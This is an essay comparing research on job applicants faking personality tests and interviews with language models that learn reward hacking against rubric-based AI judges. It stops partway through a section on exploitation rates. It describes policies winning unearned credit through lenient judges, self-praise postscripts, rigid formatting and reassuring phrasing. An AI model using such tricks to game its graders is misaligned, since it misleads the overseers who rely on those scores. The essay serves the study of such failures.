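# What research on job applicants' faking predicts about language models gaming rubric-based AI judges

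## Job applicants and language models facing a scored test

Applicant faking means deliberately distorting one's answers to get a better score when applying for a job. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study work and hiring, have researched it for decades, mostly on personality questionnaires but also on life-history forms and in interviews. A similar problem has since appeared in the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train some of these models on scores from a second language model, which checks each answer against a written list of criteria. The model being trained sometimes learns to raise its score without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Both scores are proxies, one for how well a person will do the job and the other for how good an answer is.

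### What an applicant sees

Personality tests in hiring are mostly self-reports. A typical example is the 50-item sample questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. Test takers rate how accurately short phrases such as "Am always prepared" and "Shirk my duties" describe them, on a five-point scale. Ten of the items measure conscientiousness, and each earns one to five points, so the total ranges from 10 to 50. Six of these items earn more points for agreement, and the other four, including "Shirk my duties", earn more for disagreement. The instructions include a request for honesty and a promise of absolute confidence that an employer could hardly make to an applicant. Applicants can easily tell which answers an employer would prefer. Someone who would honestly mark the middle of every conscientiousness item scores 30, but can score 40 by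 moving each answer one point in the favorable direction.

Life-history questionnaires, or biodata, cover what a person has done. *Biographical Data (Biodata) Tests*, a page from the US Office of Personnel Management, includes the example "How many books have you read in the last 6 months?" The applicant picks one of several fixed alternatives. The number of books is a fact, and other people saw the events that some biodata items cover, so an employer could in principle check some answers, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether a person is always prepared.

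In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions in the same order, and interviewers rate the answers on a common scale. OPM's *Structured Interviews* (2008) illustrates two kinds of question for testing interpersonal skills. For a behavioral question, the candidate describes a time they dealt with hostile or distressed people, what they did and what came of it. For a situational question, the candidate explains how they would handle a hypothetical case, such as an angry client whose check is overdue and who can't get anyone to help her. For behavioral questions, experienced employees write example answers for each level of the rating scale, which in OPM's version runs from 1 (Awareness) to 5 (Expert). The scale and example answers are close to the rubrics used on language models, except that OPM wants interviewers to treat the examples only as a general guide.

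### What counts as faking

*A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) defines faking as intentionally distorting answers to gain an advantage in an assessment. In hiring, this nearly always means "faking good". "Faking bad", such as exaggerating a disorder to help a legal case, is a concern in forensic and clinical work.

The definition of faking depends heavily on intention. People who sincerely believe they are more diligent than they are will score too high without faking, which psychologists call self-deception. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, adopt four types of faking from a 2011 work by Griffith and colleagues, some of which are only loosely connected to lying. Fraudulent fakers answer the opposite of what they believe about themselves. Exaggerators embellish the truth, sometimes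 without meaning to. Self-presenters try to convey the reputation they hope to have on the job. Reactive responders don't consult their self-image and instead work out what the organization would like to hear on each item. Tett and Simonet still treat reactive responding as a choice, since these applicants know what the test is for and decline to go along with it. Of the four types, it most closely resembles what a model in training does, though the word "choice" may not apply to a model.

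### How psychologists measure it

No researcher can look up an applicant's true conscientiousness, so studies of faking compare two sets of scores. They usually report the result as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group means in standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean):

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of the motivated group} - \text{mean of the honest group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

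Suppose honest test takers average 35 on the conscientiousness scale, with a standard deviation of 6, and applicants average 38. Then *d* is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant scores higher than about 69% of the honest group.

The same average of 0.5 would result if every applicant added three points, or if half of them added six and the rest told the truth. These are very different situations for an employer. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* (Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues, 2024) points out that inflation would not disturb comparisons between people if everybody inflated by the same amount and the scale had no top. In fact, people inflate by different amounts, and the scale has a maximum score.

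The cheapest research design is instructed faking. Researchers ask volunteers to answer as if they were applying for a job they really wanted, then compare those answers with ones given under instructions to be honest. *Deriving a Study Design to Examine the Frame of Reference Effect* describes the procedure. The honest answers can come from a separate group or from the same people at another sitting. Martínez and Salgado cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Viswesvaran and Ones, which found a *d* of 0.50 for separate groups and 0.70 when the same people answered twice. These figures measure how much people can fake on request, not how much applicants do fake when a job is at stake and nobody has suggested it.

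Researchers have compared real applicants with people who are not applying for anything, typically employees already in the job. Martínez and Salgado summarize three meta-analyses of such comparisons, which found average differences of 0.30, 0.53 and 0.70. The two groups contain different people, which weakens the comparison. Employees have already passed a selection procedure and spent time in the job, so part of the gap, in either direction, may have nothing to do with faking.

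Testing the same people twice, once as applicants and once when nothing depends on the result, removes that objection. Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, used this design and presented their results as the first substantial evidence that real applicants fake and that faking changes how they rank. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, later pooled 20 studies with the same design. It is the most convincing of the designs, although some of the change between sittings is ordinary measurement error, because people rarely answer a questionnaire identically twice.

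### How a rubric trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and small adjustments to the model's internal numbers make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy". Scoring is easy where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, but a medical question usually has no single correct wording to match.

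In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed to fill that gap with rubrics, which are lists of weighted written criteria for judging an answer to one prompt. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had existing language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, based on a reference answer. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric allots 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents and 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. It also includes three lesser criteria and a penalty with weight −1 for neglecting the risks of overcorrection.

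On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best rubric-based policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. The judge for the best policy read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion and the verdicts were combined in a weighted sum, which is easier to inspect. Rubric training has since spread. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, covers its use on tasks without checkable answers and also in mathematics, where a correct final answer can come from bad reasoning.

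In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong in the version with separate verdicts. The team was also from Scale AI and included Gunjal.

1. The policy receives a prompt. It does not see the rubric.
2. It produces 16 answers to that prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. The judge, a different language model, reads the prompt, an answer and the rubric. For every criterion it gives a short explanation and a yes or no. Its instructions are strict about criteria with several parts: the answer must meet all of them, unless the parts are only examples after a phrase like "such as".
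4. A formula turns the verdicts into a score between 0 and 1.
5. The training algorithm compares each score with the scores of the other answers to the same prompt.
6. An update makes the better-scoring answers more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so, and the loop continues with new prompts.

The formula in the fourth step is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

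where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Positive weights belong to things an answer should have and negative weights to faults. An answer earns the points attached to a fault by not committing it.

This example pairs a question from Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions to the judge, how to reduce electricity use at home, with an invented rubric. The answer being judged offers good tips, suggests watching the bill afterwards, and names the water heater as the biggest consumer of electricity without mentioning cost.

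| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Points | Lenient judge | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests practical ways to use less electricity | 5 | yes | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Names the biggest consumer and its rough running cost | 3 | no | 0 | yes | 3 |
| Suggests checking the meter or bill afterwards | 2 | yes | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Gives unsafe advice about wiring | −4 | no | 4 | no | 4 |
| Score | | | 11/14 | | 14/14 |

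The correct score is 11/14, or about 0.79. A judge that credits the second criterion when only half of it is met gives 14/14. Crediting "A and B" when only A is met was the most common judge error that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued. Their general formula allows the negative weight used here, although all the weights in their own data were positive. Under that formula, an answer with nothing useful and nothing unsafe in it would still score 4/14.

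### What the comparison within the group does

The algorithm for the last two steps is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, gives its central quantity, the advantage of answer $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

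Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The advantage measures an answer's difference from the group's mean in standard deviations, so the arithmetic resembles that of *d*. *OR Else* (2026) explains that an answer with a positive advantage scored above the group's average. The update makes such an answer more likely.

A group of four answers can show the effect of a judge's mistake. Three are equally good and deserve 11/14, while the fourth is the harmless, useless one and deserves 4/14. With correct verdicts, each good answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and the useless one gets −1.73. Suppose the judge wrongly credits the second criterion in just one of the good answers. Its advantage rises to +1.09, and the advantage of the other two good answers drops to +0.27, although their text is unchanged. If a certain phrasing regularly causes this mistake, training will favor answers that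 use it over equally good answers that don't, even if the policy has no information that a judge exists.

GRPO includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a small penalty, and their policies still learned to exploit a weak judge. The standard algorithm's own mathematics can also favor longer answers. According to *OR Else*, this bias was identified in work on Dr. GRPO, a later variant intended to correct it. Answers that grow longer during training therefore don't by themselves prove that the policy is exploiting its judge.

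### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the training score without improving what the score is meant to measure, or while making it worse. A lenient judge, like the one in the electricity example, makes this possible. Mahmoud and colleagues describe another way it can happen, even when the judge makes no mistakes. The rubric omits something that matters, such as a criterion against padding or false statements, and the policy raises its score by adding more of whatever the rubric does reward.

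To catch judge errors, they grade the same answers twice with the same rubric. The judge used in training gives the training score, and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) gives a reference score. The policy never trains on the panel's verdicts. If the training score keeps climbing while the reference score stalls, the policy is probably learning the judge's weaknesses. To catch omissions in the rubric, the panel compares answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric.

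Psychologists cannot hand a finished personality questionnaire to a better-informed grader, so they must have the person, or someone similar, answer under different conditions. The panel is not always right, but its members agreed with medical and science experts about as closely as human graders agree with one another on comparable tasks.

Psychologists have decades of results on how common faking is, which traps catch it, and which question formats and warnings reduce it. Some of these findings may also hold for a language model trained on a judge's verdicts. No study appears to have tested the comparison as a whole, though researchers have tested parts of it directly on models. The rest is inference from people to models and deserves less trust until someone tests it.

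## What makes gaming likely, and how a model in training differs from an applicant

An applicant who is ready to lie in an interview also needs the skill to do it, and the interview has to leave room for a lie. Levashina and Campion, in *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview* (2006), combine these three conditions in a formula:

$$\text{Faking} = f(\text{Capacity} \times \text{Willingness} \times \text{Opportunity})$$

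Capacity includes speaking well, reading other people, general intelligence, and knowing what a question measures and what the job calls for. For example, an applicant for a nursing job who is asked "Can you handle seeing someone suffer?" has to realize that "no" sounds kind but is the wrong answer. Willingness depends on both character and circumstance, including integrity, the need for approval, resentment about unfair treatment in earlier interviews, and the applicant's estimate of the risk of getting caught. Opportunity depends on the interview, and it increases with hypothetical questions, answers that nobody can verify, a single interviewer, and a ban on follow-up questions.

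Because the three factors multiply, faking should hardly ever occur if one of them is missing. Contributions within each factor add up, so an employer who drops hypothetical questions still leaves some opportunity to fake if the interview is short. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, a scale Levashina and Campion don't use. An applicant with 0.9 for capacity, 0.9 for willingness and 0.1 for opportunity gets a product of 0.08, and raising opportunity to 0.5 lifts it to 0.41. Levashina and Campion derived the formula and its 19 propositions from earlier research on personality tests and deception, but did not test them.

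### The three factors in training

Opportunity translates easily: it consists of the judge's predictable mistakes and the rubric's omissions.

For a model in training, capacity includes both whether the policy can produce the exploit and how often it does so by chance, since training can only reinforce answers that have appeared. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments used 16 answers per prompt. An exploit that occurs once in 1,000 answers would appear in about 1.6% of such groups of 16, while one that occurs once in ten answers would appear in about 81%.

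Unlike the other factors, willingness is effectively a constant, supplied by the training loop. Training reinforces whatever scored well, so the policy doesn't need to want a high score, and integrity and the fear of getting caught play no part.

Some evidence for this comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which compares two related models on the same software-tool tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had extra reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in the scoring far more often than DeepSeek-V3. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the rates as 13.9% and 0.6% and treats them as suggestive evidence about a single model family. Models can also have the tendency before they train on a task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models with no training on the task earned high visible scores in simple simulated worlds while doing badly on a hidden safety objective.

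Training can produce gaming without intent, but something resembling intent can still develop. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) follows models through training on a flawed score and finds that certain abilities develop in a regular order before hacking becomes common. The models first get better at assessing whether their own answers are correct, then at predicting the score an answer will get, and then at reasoning about exploits. When accurate scoring suppressed the hacking, the underlying ability remained, and hacking returned quickly once the flawed score was back. Levashina and Campion similarly propose that past faking gives people practice, makes them less anxious about doing it again and helps them recognize the next opportunity.

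Their model also predicts only whether people fake, not whether they succeed. If an employer verifies the answers after the interview, the lie may fail, but the applicant has already told it, so checking changes an applicant's behavior only if the applicant expects it. In training, attempt and success are much harder to separate. An exploit that the judge doesn't reward gives an answer no advantage over the others in its group, so training doesn't reinforce it. Making the judge more accurate should therefore change what the policy does even if the policy has no information about the improvement, though this is an inference from how the algorithm works.

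### How much ability matters in people

If faking takes ability, abler applicants should inflate their scores more. Individual studies had disagreed about this. *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores in selection situations* (Schilling, Becker and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 of them, with 46,265 participants. Few of the studies reported how faking related to ability in individuals, so the meta-analysis used an indirect measure, the correlation between intelligence and personality scores. The correlation between intelligence and conscientiousness was 0.001 when nothing was at stake and 0.13 in real or simulated selection. For emotional stability, the corresponding correlations were 0.04 and 0.18. These figures are corrected for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability.

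Most of the increase for conscientiousness came from the laboratory, where the correlation was 0.25, against 0.08 among real applicants. Schilling and colleagues had predicted that it would be higher in the laboratory. Laboratory volunteers all get the same instruction or cover story, so they are about equally motivated, and differences in ability show up more clearly. Real applicants vary a lot in how much they want to fake. By the same reasoning, the laboratory volunteers are the better comparison for a policy in training, which is constantly pushed toward higher scores. But a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

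Faking a lot is also different from faking well. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The "g" in Faking*, asked 210 people to fill in two personality questionnaires as if they were applying for each of three familiar jobs. They then compared each faked profile with an ideal one, based on ratings by people experienced in the job. Crystallized intelligence, roughly a person's store of acquired knowledge, was the best predictor of how closely the faked profile matched the ideal. General mental ability and skill at reading emotions had weaker effects. Older studies that Levashina and Campion cite also show that knowledge helps. Advanced students in an industrial psychology course could raise their scores on one personality inventory by an average of 30 percentile points, while high school students and younger undergraduates raised theirs by only 9.

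### Planting a bias in the judge

Researchers can measure a person's ability to fake, but they can't decide what a particular lie will be worth and then watch it spread. With a policy they can. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL, which has a known weakness in its scoring. One judge grades each answer against the rubric in the usual way, which gives a clean score. A second judge looks only for one particular feature that has nothing to do with the rubric, and its verdict adds a bonus:

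$$\text{training score} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The clean score runs from 0 to 1, so a half-right answer with the feature ties with a perfect answer without it.

The team tried four biases, adding each to training on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a collection of instruction-following tasks). The lexical bias favored certain wording, such as "empower" in one dataset and a "feel free" closing in the other. The tone bias favored warm or reassuring phrases at the end. The self-praise bias rewarded answers that included praise of their own quality, such as a postscript saying that the response met every requirement. The format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure. In all eight settings, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the GRPO algorithm.

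They counted hacking as having begun only when the training score had diverged from the clean score and the feature was common among the top-scoring answers. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they used 12 pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often as the onset.

| Bias | Dataset | Onset (training step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
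| Lexical | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Lexical | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Tone | VerInstruct | none | | |
| Format | HealthBench | none | | |

The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before hacking had started in any of the runs. It compares how common the feature is in good answers, with a clean score above 0.5, and in the rest:

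$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

In this formula, $p$ is the share of good answers that have the feature, and $q$ is the share of the other answers that have it. If 20% of good answers and 30% of the others contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.43, and their ratio would be 0.58. A ratio below 1 means that the feature is more common in poor answers than in good ones.

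Features with higher ratios generally became exploits sooner. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that as ordinary improvement makes good answers more likely, it also makes the features that usually come with them more likely, so the bonus has more examples to act on. Self-praise went with poor answers, so early training worked against it.

This is plausible, but it rests on only six runs, and much of the evidence comes from the two self-praise runs. Of the three runs with the earliest onsets, the one with the highest ratio had the latest onset. Onset may also depend a good deal on luck and on the details of training. In experiments on coding tasks, *SimHack* (2026) found that a policy that hacked more at the start didn't necessarily get sooner to the point where half its answers were hacks. Repeated runs of the same setup also reached that point at different times.

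The evidence on capacity is more direct. In five of the six hacked runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset, but the format bias on VerInstruct spread slowly. Wang and colleagues also asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, in 300 trials. It produced the required words every time, the tone in 99% of trials and self-praise in 95%, but the three-part format in only 66%.

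A bigger bonus did little to help the policy master a difficult exploit. With the format bias, going from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. A bigger bonus did help the policy find an exploit sooner. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, the onset came at step 133 with the smallest bonus, at 91 with the middle one and at 70 with the largest.

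In two settings the policy never exploited the bonus, though it was available throughout. Wang and colleagues suspect that reassuring closings are so rare in instruction-following tasks, and rigid structures so rare in medical answers, that the policy hardly ever produced one for training to reinforce. They didn't test this explanation, and a longer run might have ended differently. But it fits the multiplicative formula well, since the formula predicts little gaming when capacity is near zero, even with plenty of opportunity.

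Where hacking occurred, the policies performed worse at their actual task than a policy trained without the bonus. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on clean scores alone, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

These results come from one small model and deliberately crude biases. A real judge's weaknesses probably add less to the score and are harder to tell apart. The clean score is also imperfect, differing from two team members' ratings by 0.095 on average. Still, CHERRL directly tests whether capacity limits gaming in models, while the evidence for people is only correlational.

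### Second attempts, rumors and thousands of tries

Most applicants take a given test once. They may learn whether they passed, but rarely which answers helped. A model in training is repeatedly scored on its answers and adjusted. If each training step covered 64 prompts with 16 answers each, 400 steps would produce about 410,000 scored answers.

The closest human case comes from a nationwide US retailer, where 32,311 people took an online personality test when applying for management jobs. Landers, Sackett and Tuzinski (2011) analyzed the test in *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking* and found that some applicants marked only 1s and 5s, the two ends of the scale. This became more common over time among people who already worked for the company, but not among outsiders, which suggests that a tip was going around. *Combatting Lying on Personality Tests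 with Interactive Warnings* (2012), a NeoAcademic blog post about the study, reports that up to 6% of applicants answered this way and notes that the trick would produce a very low score on many other tests.

Internal applicants who failed the test and took it again scored substantially higher and gave more extreme answers. Hausknecht (2010), in *Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects*, quotes figures from an earlier version of this study, in which 470 managers improved by a *d* of 0.72 to 1.17, depending on the trait.

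Hausknecht's own data come from applicants for supervisory jobs at hotels and casinos. Of the 357 people who repeated the test, 301 had failed the first time. The other 56 had passed but had to take it again, for example because their result had expired. Those who had failed changed their answers and gained an average of 0.23, with gains of 0.4 to 0.6 on some traits, while those who had passed gave much the same answers as before and changed by an average of −0.02. Part of the first group's gain is probably chance, because people with unusually low scores tend to do better next time whatever they do. Hausknecht explains the contrast by the law of effect, the principle that people repeat behavior that paid off and drop behavior that didn't. This principle also describes well what GRPO does to a policy's answers.

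Repeating a test may not by itself raise people's scores much. Van Iddekinge and Morgeson (2011) call the results on retesting in employment inconsistent, since several studies found small gains or none. In one study that Hausknecht discusses, outside applicants for customer service jobs gained no more than 0.10 on any scale. Hausknecht suggests that internal candidates can gain more because they get feedback and tips from colleagues. At the hotel and casino company, internal candidates received a three-page summary of their results, while outsiders learned only whether they had passed. Information about what earns points may be what produces the gains, and a model in training gets a great deal of it. An exploit can also spread in training, much as a rumor spreads among applicants, because an update based on one answer that contains the exploit changes the model that writes all later answers.

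Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a policy that found such an exploit by accident. Su's team was comparing 16 training runs for an unrelated project. In 12 of them, GPT-4o judged whether the answers to at least some questions agreed with a known correct answer. These questions had no rubric, so the case only resembles rubric-based training. One run, again with Qwen3-4B, looked normal for about 400 steps. Then the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

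The policy's knowledge had not improved. In a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, while only 6.7% contained the correct answer. (Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak of the training curve.) The policy had begun writing long responses with headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. To see whether the formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o restructure answers from other models without changing their content. The judge's acceptance rate for these answers rose by 7 to 13 percentage points.

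Like marking only 1s and 5s, this style of answering raises the score regardless of the content. Marking 1s and 5s spread by word of mouth at the retailer over about a year, while the style in Su's run took over within a few hundred steps. None of the other 11 runs with the same judge exploited the weakness, so opportunity alone was not enough. Su's team later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and has not seen the problem since. That is encouraging but weak evidence that the change helped, because a problem that occurred in one run out of 12 could easily not recur for a while by chance.

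### Deciding which findings could carry over

These differences suggest that a finding about applicants is more likely to apply to a model in training if it depends on the structure of the measurement rather than on applicants' fears, beliefs and effort.

The proposition that people fake less when they think they might get caught depends on fear, which has no counterpart in the training algorithm. The retesting results are more likely to apply to models. An applicant's persistence depends on motivation, but feedback helps because the second test rewards the same answers as the first. A judge that keeps making the same mistake also keeps rewarding the same answers.

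Many findings will apply only partly to models in training. Asking for written details may discourage applicants from faking because providing them is tedious, and it also gives the employer something to check. Only the checking has an obvious counterpart in training. Even a measure that has a counterpart may not work, since an obstacle that defeats most people on their only attempt may not stop a model trained on several hundred thousand scored answers.

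The test could also be too strict about beliefs. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found that models learn to predict their scores before they start hacking. If so, changing a model's predictions might change its behavior, somewhat as changing an applicant's expectations does, but only experiments on models can settle whether it would.

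## How often applicants and models game their scores

Estimates of how common faking is vary widely, largely because researchers measure different things. Some measure how much scores rise on average, while others count how many people raise their scores. Interview researchers ask candidates which of several dozen tactics they used. For language models, the closest equivalent is the share of newly earned points that stronger judges would not have awarded.

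### How far scores rise

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Across all types of job, applicants scored clearly higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability but barely higher on openness and extraversion. For some jobs, such as sales, the order of the traits by size of gap was substantially different. This suggests that applicants inflate the traits the job seems to require.

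Testing the same people twice gives larger figures. Hu and Connelly found moderately higher scores when a job depended on the result, and ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) quotes two of their average increases, 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion. Scores rise further when researchers ask volunteers to pose as ideal candidates. *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) gives the results by trait from Viswesvaran and Ones's 1999 meta-analysis, for volunteers who answered both honestly and as fakers.

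| Trait | Applicants against non-applicants (Birkeland and colleagues) | Same people, with and without a job at stake (Hu and Connelly) | Same people, honest and told to fake (Viswesvaran and Ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Emotional stability | 0.44 | | 0.93 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Openness | 0.13 | | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | | | 0.47 |

By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By that standard, faking can look small or large depending on the study design, and openness is the clearest example. Volunteers who are told to look good raise their openness scores by 0.76, while applicants outscore non-applicants by only 0.13. Volunteers seem to inflate their scores on every trait, while applicants seem to focus mainly on the traits they think the employer cares about.

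The low figure for extraversion in the first column may understate faking, because the comparison group is often made up of employees who were already selected for their jobs. Huber and colleagues also mention employee turnover and differences in how seriously the two groups take the test.

The two-sitting design avoids these problems, but its results depend on which sitting comes first. Hu and Connelly found a stronger effect in studies where people took the test as applicants and then again with nothing at stake. Luck could explain part of this. If most of the people who return for the second test got the job, some of them will have scored high the first time by chance, and their scores would fall even if they hadn't faked. When the test with nothing at stake comes first, people may remember their honest answers and be reluctant to change them much as applicants.

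Some samples of real applicants show larger score gaps than volunteers who are told to fake. Anglim et al. (2017) compared 1,613 job applicants with 1,613 people who took the same 200-item questionnaire for research. Applicants scored higher by 0.73 on extraversion, 0.86 on honesty-humility (a trait that covers sincerity and modesty) and 1.06 on agreeableness. The extraversion gap is more than six times the average in Birkeland and colleagues, and larger than the average for volunteers told to fake. This gap comes from a single comparison between different people, so it may include real differences between the groups.

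### How many people fake

To count the people who fake, researchers have to judge each person's score, not just the average. Griffith and colleagues could do this because they retested real applicants. According to Seitz and colleagues, 30% to 50% of those applicants had raised their scores by more than measurement error would normally explain.

These figures imply that a minority of applicants raised their scores by a large amount. If 30% to 50% of applicants produced the whole average rise of 0.59 standard deviations in conscientiousness, they raised their own scores by an average of 1.2 to 2 standard deviations. On a scale from 10 to 50 with a standard deviation of 6, that is 7 to 12 points. This estimate is rough because it combines different samples, and the true figure is probably lower because people who exaggerated too little to stand out also contributed to the average.

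Asking people directly whether they fake has an obvious weakness, and the randomized-response technique is a way around it. In a simple version, each respondent rolls a die in secret. Anyone who rolls a one must answer "yes", whatever the truth, and everyone else answers honestly. A "yes" then incriminates nobody, because the researcher doesn't know who rolled a one. The researcher does know how many forced answers to expect, and can subtract them:

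$$\text{share who fake} = \frac{y - p}{1 - p}$$

$y$ is the share of respondents who answer "yes", and $p$ is the probability of a forced "yes", which is one in six here. If 43% answer "yes", the estimate is (0.43 − 0.167) / 0.833, or about 32%.

Seitz and colleagues cite an estimate by König and colleagues, who used randomized response, that 32% of US job applicants exaggerate their positive attributes. This falls within the range from retesting, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence because the two methods count different people. Retesting counts people whose scores on one questionnaire changed a lot, whether or not they would call that exaggeration. Randomized response counts people who recognize their own behavior in the question, even if they exaggerated only slightly, and it misses anyone who still doesn't trust the die to hide their answer. A narrower definition gives a lower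 figure. In one sample, 24% of applicants claimed experience of something that doesn't exist.

### Interviews

Interview studies give much higher numbers. Levashina and Campion, in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (2007), collected 125 ways of faking from earlier research, popular books on interviewing, and conversations with 35 students who were looking for work. They reduced the list to a questionnaire of 54 items, which fall into four groups:

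- Ingratiation covers insincere attempts to be liked, such as pretending to share the interviewer's views.
- Slight image creation is exaggeration, for example of one's responsibilities in an earlier job.
- Image protection means hiding things, such as the true reason for leaving a job.
- Extensive image creation is the closest to lying. It includes constructing stories, inventing skills or achievements, and borrowing other people's experiences.

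Undergraduates looking for jobs rated how much they had used each tactic, from 1 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very great extent"). One group of 589 reported on all their interviews so far. Another 85 filled in the form within a day of a real interview, and a third group of 151 did so after a mock interview in an experiment on question types and follow-up questions.

| Type of faking | All interviews so far | One real interview | Mock interview | Average extent, real interview |
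|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 99% | 99% | 93% | 2.1 |
| Ingratiation | 99% | 95% | 77% | 2.6 |
| Slight image creation | 99% | 95% | 85% | 2.2 |
| Image protection | 96% | 86% | 87% | 1.9 |
| Extensive image creation | 92% | 80% | 65% | 1.6 |
| – Constructing | 71% | 64% | 52% | 1.7 |
| – Inventing | 88% | 75% | 58% | 1.8 |
| – Borrowing | 43% | 34% | 28% | 1.4 |

Levashina and Campion report that over 90% of candidates faked in some way, and that 28% to 75% faked in ways close to lying. The 28% figure is for borrowing in the mock interviews, and the 75% figure is for inventing in the real ones. Among the students who looked back on all their interviews, 88% had invented something.

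These percentages appear to count anyone who admitted to a tactic even "to a little extent". The average ratings suggest milder faking. Extensive image creation averaged 1.6 after a real interview, between "no extent" and "a little extent". With 54 items, very few people can truthfully mark the lowest rating every time, especially when the items include feigning agreement with an interviewer. A total close to 100% therefore reflects the breadth of the definition as much as the students' honesty.

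The students also had little work experience, and more experienced candidates may fake differently. But the questionnaires were anonymous, and nobody had asked the students to fake. *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020) similarly concluded that most applicants fake at least to some degree.

Rates were generally lower in the mock interviews. Levashina and Campion suggest this may be because candidates had less to gain and the structured questions left less room for faking, which match two factors in their earlier formula. Simulated interviews without instructions to fake may therefore understate how much applicants fake, whereas studies that tell people to fake personality tests tend to overstate it.

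### False credit in training

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a policy earns points it doesn't deserve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other training settings the same.

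They chose the judges by having candidate models grade answers that the policy had written before training, then comparing the verdicts with the majority vote of their panel of three stronger models. The strong judge agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Developers commonly use judges like the weak one, partly because they are much cheaper to run.

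Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not accept it at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

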